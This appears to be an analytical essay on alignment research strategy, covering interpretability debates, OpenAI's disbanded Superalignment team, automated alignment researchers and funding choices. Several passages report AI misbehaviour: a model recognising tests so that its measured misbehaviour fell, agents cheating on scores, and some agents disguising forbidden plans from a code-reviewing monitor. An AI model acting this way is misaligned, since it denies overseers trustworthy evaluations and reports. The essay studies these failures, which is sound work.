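Wentworth explains how this happens with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge between them. He has some toy results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made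 no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds.

A field can drift toward easy problems even if nobody in it is foolish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers start, half on the hard problem and half on easy ones. Each year 80 percent of those on easy problems stay, but only 20 percent of those on the hard one do. After three years, about 26 people are still working on easy problems, and probably nobody is working on the hard one.

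Wentworth thinks many people also shy away from the hard part as soon as they see it. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that a clever system could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it. Some failures would then be undetectable, so trial and error would stop working. She briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and returns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the switch, for example by saying that her work will help align near-term systems, which will then solve the rest.

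His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. In his experience, they see ways to approach the hard problems where others see none. He would keep them mostly separate from the present field so that they don't pick up its habits.

Wentworth takes it as given that most researchers are avoiding the hard part, and links to other people's arguments for it. He also admits that his selection story would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones, so it can't show that they are the wrong ones. His evidence about physicists is his own impression, and selection could mislead him there too, because physicists who feel they are making progress will stay whether or not they are right.

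Avoiding a direct attack can also be sensible. Mathematicians have proved that three families of argument can't settle P versus NP, so many who care about the question work on neighbouring problems that they expect to have to solve first. A researcher could defend working on debate in the same way, but Carol had no such proof when she gave up on the direct approach after a few seconds.

### Understanding first, or measurable results first?

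Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* examine the calculations inside a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer networks completely, and Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers that aim probably dead.

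Nanda's team explained its change of direction at the end of November 2025 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now picks problems it thinks matter for the safety of human-level AI and tests its ideas on a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that should track the real goal.

The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 percent because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts and subtracted the direction in which it differed. The model then misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. The fix was only partial, so the true rate may be higher, and the good scores that Leike reported for the same model are harder to interpret.

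Nanda's team had learned to distrust an intermediate measure. It spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The team hoped each entry would stand for one idea that a person could recognise. It measured how closely the combination reproduced the original activity, and the score improved, but nobody knew what the remaining error meant. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For instance, it predicted that detectors built from dictionary entries would cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The team then cut back this line of research.

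Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself and not the company. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing messages, where each experiment gives a small and perhaps misleading clue. Full understanding would be like opening a debugger and seeing at once which assumptions were wrong. He also expects human-level AI to look very different from current models, and developers who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

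Gao says that his kind of research has good feedback too. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a *circuit*, a set of parts that together produce the behaviour. The circuit had more than two dozen components, with over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models designed to be simple, so part of the improvement comes from studying an easier subject. Gao also concedes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures.

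One commenter called full understanding unattainable because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one question would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Another commenter saw a limit to the pragmatic approach. If developers find a warning signal inside a model and train the model until the signal disappears, the model may learn to hide the problem.

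In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Ngo used his argument about unforeseeable discoveries to criticize the pragmatic plan. He also thinks much of the field has settled for small reductions in risk and no longer tries to solve the problem. One reply was that most progress comes from small steps, and that many people sincerely expect such steps to work in alignment. Ngo's examples, Newton and Darwin, may also reflect survivorship bias.

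*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* makes a third proposal, which tries to combine the two approaches by training AI assistants to understand other models. One such assistant has two parts. The first compresses a model's internal activity into a short list of concepts, which people can inspect, and the second must predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. This would scale better than human effort, but people would have to trust the assistant about anything the list left out.

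The sides disagree less about what to do than their titles suggest. Nanda's team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and the commenter who thought Gao's goal unattainable still wanted his research to continue. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much time researchers have. Nanda's team wants work that is useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five years. Gao's case is stronger if researchers have longer than that.

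### Four years and a fifth of the chips

OpenAI tried to run alignment as a mission with a deadline. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

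AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher of about human ability and have it solve the rest of the problem. This is close to Carol's reason for leaving the hard part alone, although the team also planned to train models to misbehave on purpose and check that its methods caught them. According to a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, the team would have to convince machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem to count as successful.

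OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to the promised share and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year, a fourfold difference. The company could also have met the pledge by supplying 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

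OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, answered that the company would concentrate on testing models under development, with "a very tight feedback loop". Quick feedback also helped the fast programs, but the tests Altman and Brockman described apply to systems that people can still check.

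This doesn't show whether a well-funded mission would have worked, because the team, like American fusion research, had a target date but never got the budget meant to go with it. It did publish one paper, on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Fusion's planners had at least estimated the cost of each year of their plan, so Congress and its critics could see the shortfall. A funder who wants such a pledge to hold should ask for the amount due each quarter and for someone outside the company to check that it is delivered.

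### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic pursued the idea of an automated researcher after the team ended. Leike moved there, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, later helped write the main report on Anthropic's version.

Anthropic began with a single, well-defined problem, which was how to train a strong model on a weak one's answers. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for better ways to do this. Two human researchers had recovered 23 percent of the performance gap in seven days. The agents recovered 97 percent in five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, which the agents hadn't worked on. It made no significant difference on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

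In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and receive a score. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

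share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. An agent that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, which discouraged agents from exploiting the quirks of one test.

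| Test | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents worked on | 26 to 96 percent of the gap closed, depending on the failure | Best of roughly 150 attempts |
| A benchmark they never saw | Better than the untrained model on all ten failures | Sometimes a different part of a benchmark they had worked on |
| Larger models | Gains held on models up to 4.7 times the size | No test after long further training on other tasks |
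| Simulated conversations | Safer in almost every setting | One AI model was both examiner and judge |
| Proposals by 28 human researchers | Agents did better on all seven failures compared | The humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise |

Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while six human researchers' proposals averaged 20 percent. This favors the agents because it compares the best of many attempts with the average of six proposals. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

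Another experiment came closer to the plan of having one AI system align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. That is impressive for so little work. But Sonnet 5 was barely weaker than the model it was aligning, at 156 against 158 on a general index of AI capability, so researchers can learn little from the experiment about much larger gaps.

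### What a specified failure leaves out

Chen and colleagues could only work on failures that people already knew how to measure. They also dropped any benchmark on which the model already scored above 0.9, because it left too little room for improvement. That makes sense in an experiment, but it rules out rare failures. Their benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 200 has a 2 percent chance of catching it.

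Failures that take a long time to appear are also missing. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour. Some of the worst behaviour may emerge only when a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see it reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Slow feedback also kept companies away from long cancer trials.

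The check for side effects was also weak. Agents had to preserve a model's general abilities, but the check used too few questions to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retraining the same model to get a higher score by chance. Some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. The researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might evade it.

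Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think the larger danger is research that nobody can score. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that automated researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Many alignment tasks have no clear criteria, and people's judgement of them is systematically flawed, so errors will go undetected. The agents will also tend to make the same errors because they share training data and methods.

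Suppose, with invented numbers, that five reviews of a safety claim each have a 20 percent chance of missing a serious flaw. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the flaw falls in a blind spot all five share, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 1 in 10. Treating the reviews as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about 300, even if every reviewer were honest.

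*Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a hopeful reply. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of checking, and automated experimenters could do much to test and improve the systems that handle the rest. The essay accepts that conceptual research is harder to judge, because people can do little more than think about it. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because they could measure them, so their results support the claim about experimental research but give no evidence about conceptual research.

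### How much work is left?

Roger Dearnaley, who wrote *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, puts the work on alignment so far at about 10,000 person-years. How much remains depends on which problem on Olah's scale alignment most resembles:

| If the total is like | Person-years left | Time for 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 5,000–20,000 | 1–4 years |
| Dearnaley's own guess | 40,000–90,000 | 8–18 years |
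| Rocketry through Apollo | More than 3 million | More than 650 years |

P versus NP doesn't fit this table. Dearnaley guesses that it might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years in all, far less than Apollo, even though it is further up the scale. He suggests that beyond Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on an idea nobody has had. Funders can hire engineers, but they can't reliably buy such an idea. So they can't judge from person-years alone whether more money will help.

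Dearnaley doubts that alignment is that hard. Safety in most industries comes from adding precautions, finding the gaps and patching them, and he expects AI safety to be more like air safety than cryptography. But engineers learned which precautions to add from boiler explosions and plane crashes. If Hubinger is right that developers will have to trust a method before they can test it on a superintelligent system, they won't have similar failures to learn from.

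The AI models that supplied these numbers gave widely different estimates. One of ChatGPT's ranges for alignment was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700, and Dearnaley couldn't find out why. The 10,000 figure is the geometric mean of the lowest and highest figures he collected. His estimate of the work left depends even more on his judgement that the field is 10 to 20 percent done. If it were 1 percent done, the same method would leave 990,000 person-years.

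If alignment needs anywhere near as much work as Apollo did, finishing it soon would take a great deal of AI labour. Dearnaley imagines well-behaved AI systems contributing millions of person-years within a few years while humans plan and check the work. He adds that safety research needs an unusual amount of checking, the step Bowkis and colleagues trust least.

### Where to put the next researcher

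The record of slow programs is a reason to fund several routes and to check what they share. Companies backed 70 amyloid compounds for Alzheimer's disease, and nearly all depended on the same assumption. Alignment projects such as interpretability, audits and automated research can overlap in the same way. For example, monitors like the one that caught the cheating agents work best while models write their intentions into their reasoning, so projects that rely on such monitors share that limitation. Automated researchers may reduce variety further, since 98 percent of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried against flattery used one published technique. In the April experiment, giving each agent a different starting point helped a lot.

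However, a small field that pursues many routes may finish none of them. In the model of problem choice, pursuing separate routes protected much better against a part being impossible than against it being merely difficult. So funders who think alignment may need an idea that doesn't exist should spread their money more widely than those who think it is a large engineering job.

The programs also suggest working early on the part most likely to block the rest. Fusion researchers put off the blanket and the wall materials for decades while they improved confinement. In the example with five parts, 50 people need 55 years whatever order they choose, but if they started early on the part they would otherwise leave until last, they would find out much sooner how long it was going to take, while they could still change approach or warn the people relying on them.

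However, alignment researchers don't agree on which part of the problem is the hard part, and an early attempt at it can fail for lack of tools, as the search for a human leukaemia virus did. Later AI systems might also make the hard part easier to solve. A funder could respond by keeping the early effort small and changing how it judges the results. Under present incentives, Alice leaves and her few months of work are lost. If she got another grant for a careful account of why she was stuck, the next person could start from there.

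Funders should also give limited weight to quick success on the easy parts of a problem. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that current methods will carry over to superintelligence. Good results on today's models are 95 percent likely if the methods will carry over, and perhaps 80 percent likely even if they won't, because today's models are easier to align. Seeing good results should then raise that person's confidence only from 50 to 54 percent. Leike could fairly object that the results become more informative as the tests get harder. To find out whether the methods will carry over, funders should favour experiments whose likely results differ between the two cases, such as having a much weaker model align a much stronger one.

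That requires better measures of success. Nanda's team suggests asking whether success on a proxy task would really make the researchers think they were closer to the goal. In one task that passes this test, one group secretly trains a goal into a model and another group tries to find it. The first group knows the right answer, so the score is objective. But a planted goal may be easier to find than one that a model developed by itself, and people tend to aim at whatever is measured. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model openly states its plan to lie, which would pass a benchmark but miss real deception.

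### More researchers or more time?

Dearnaley recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, delaying superintelligence as well. If the field has 1,500 full-time people and grows by 25 percent a year, it would complete 40,000 person-years of work in about 9 years and 90,000 in about 12. At 50 percent a year, it would take about 6.5 and 8.5 years. Doubling the growth rate would therefore save 2.5 to 4 years, so delaying superintelligence by that long would help about as much.

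Extra people help only with work that can be divided among them, while extra time also helps with experiments that nobody can speed up. New recruits may also drift towards the easy problems, as Bob did. OpenAI invited machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment to join its team, but the research on scientists who change subject suggests their first work in a new field will have less impact than their old work did. But a funder can hire people without anyone else's consent, while a delay requires competing companies, and probably governments, to agree.

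When OpenAI announced its team, the technology entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for delay in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. People who think the hard part of alignment needs an idea nobody has had yet have the most reason to agree, because on their view more money is least likely to help.

A pause could also leave researchers without examples of the failures they want to study. Nanda's team thinks some problems are best left until models are capable enough to show them clearly, and it changed direction partly because newer models display scheming and test recognition that older ones did not. If developers stopped before a dangerous kind of failure had appeared, researchers would have more time but no example of it. Developers could instead stop just after it appeared in a system they could still control, so that researchers could spend the whole pause working on it.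 They would then have to agree beforehand which failures should trigger a stop, and be able to detect them in models that recognise tests.
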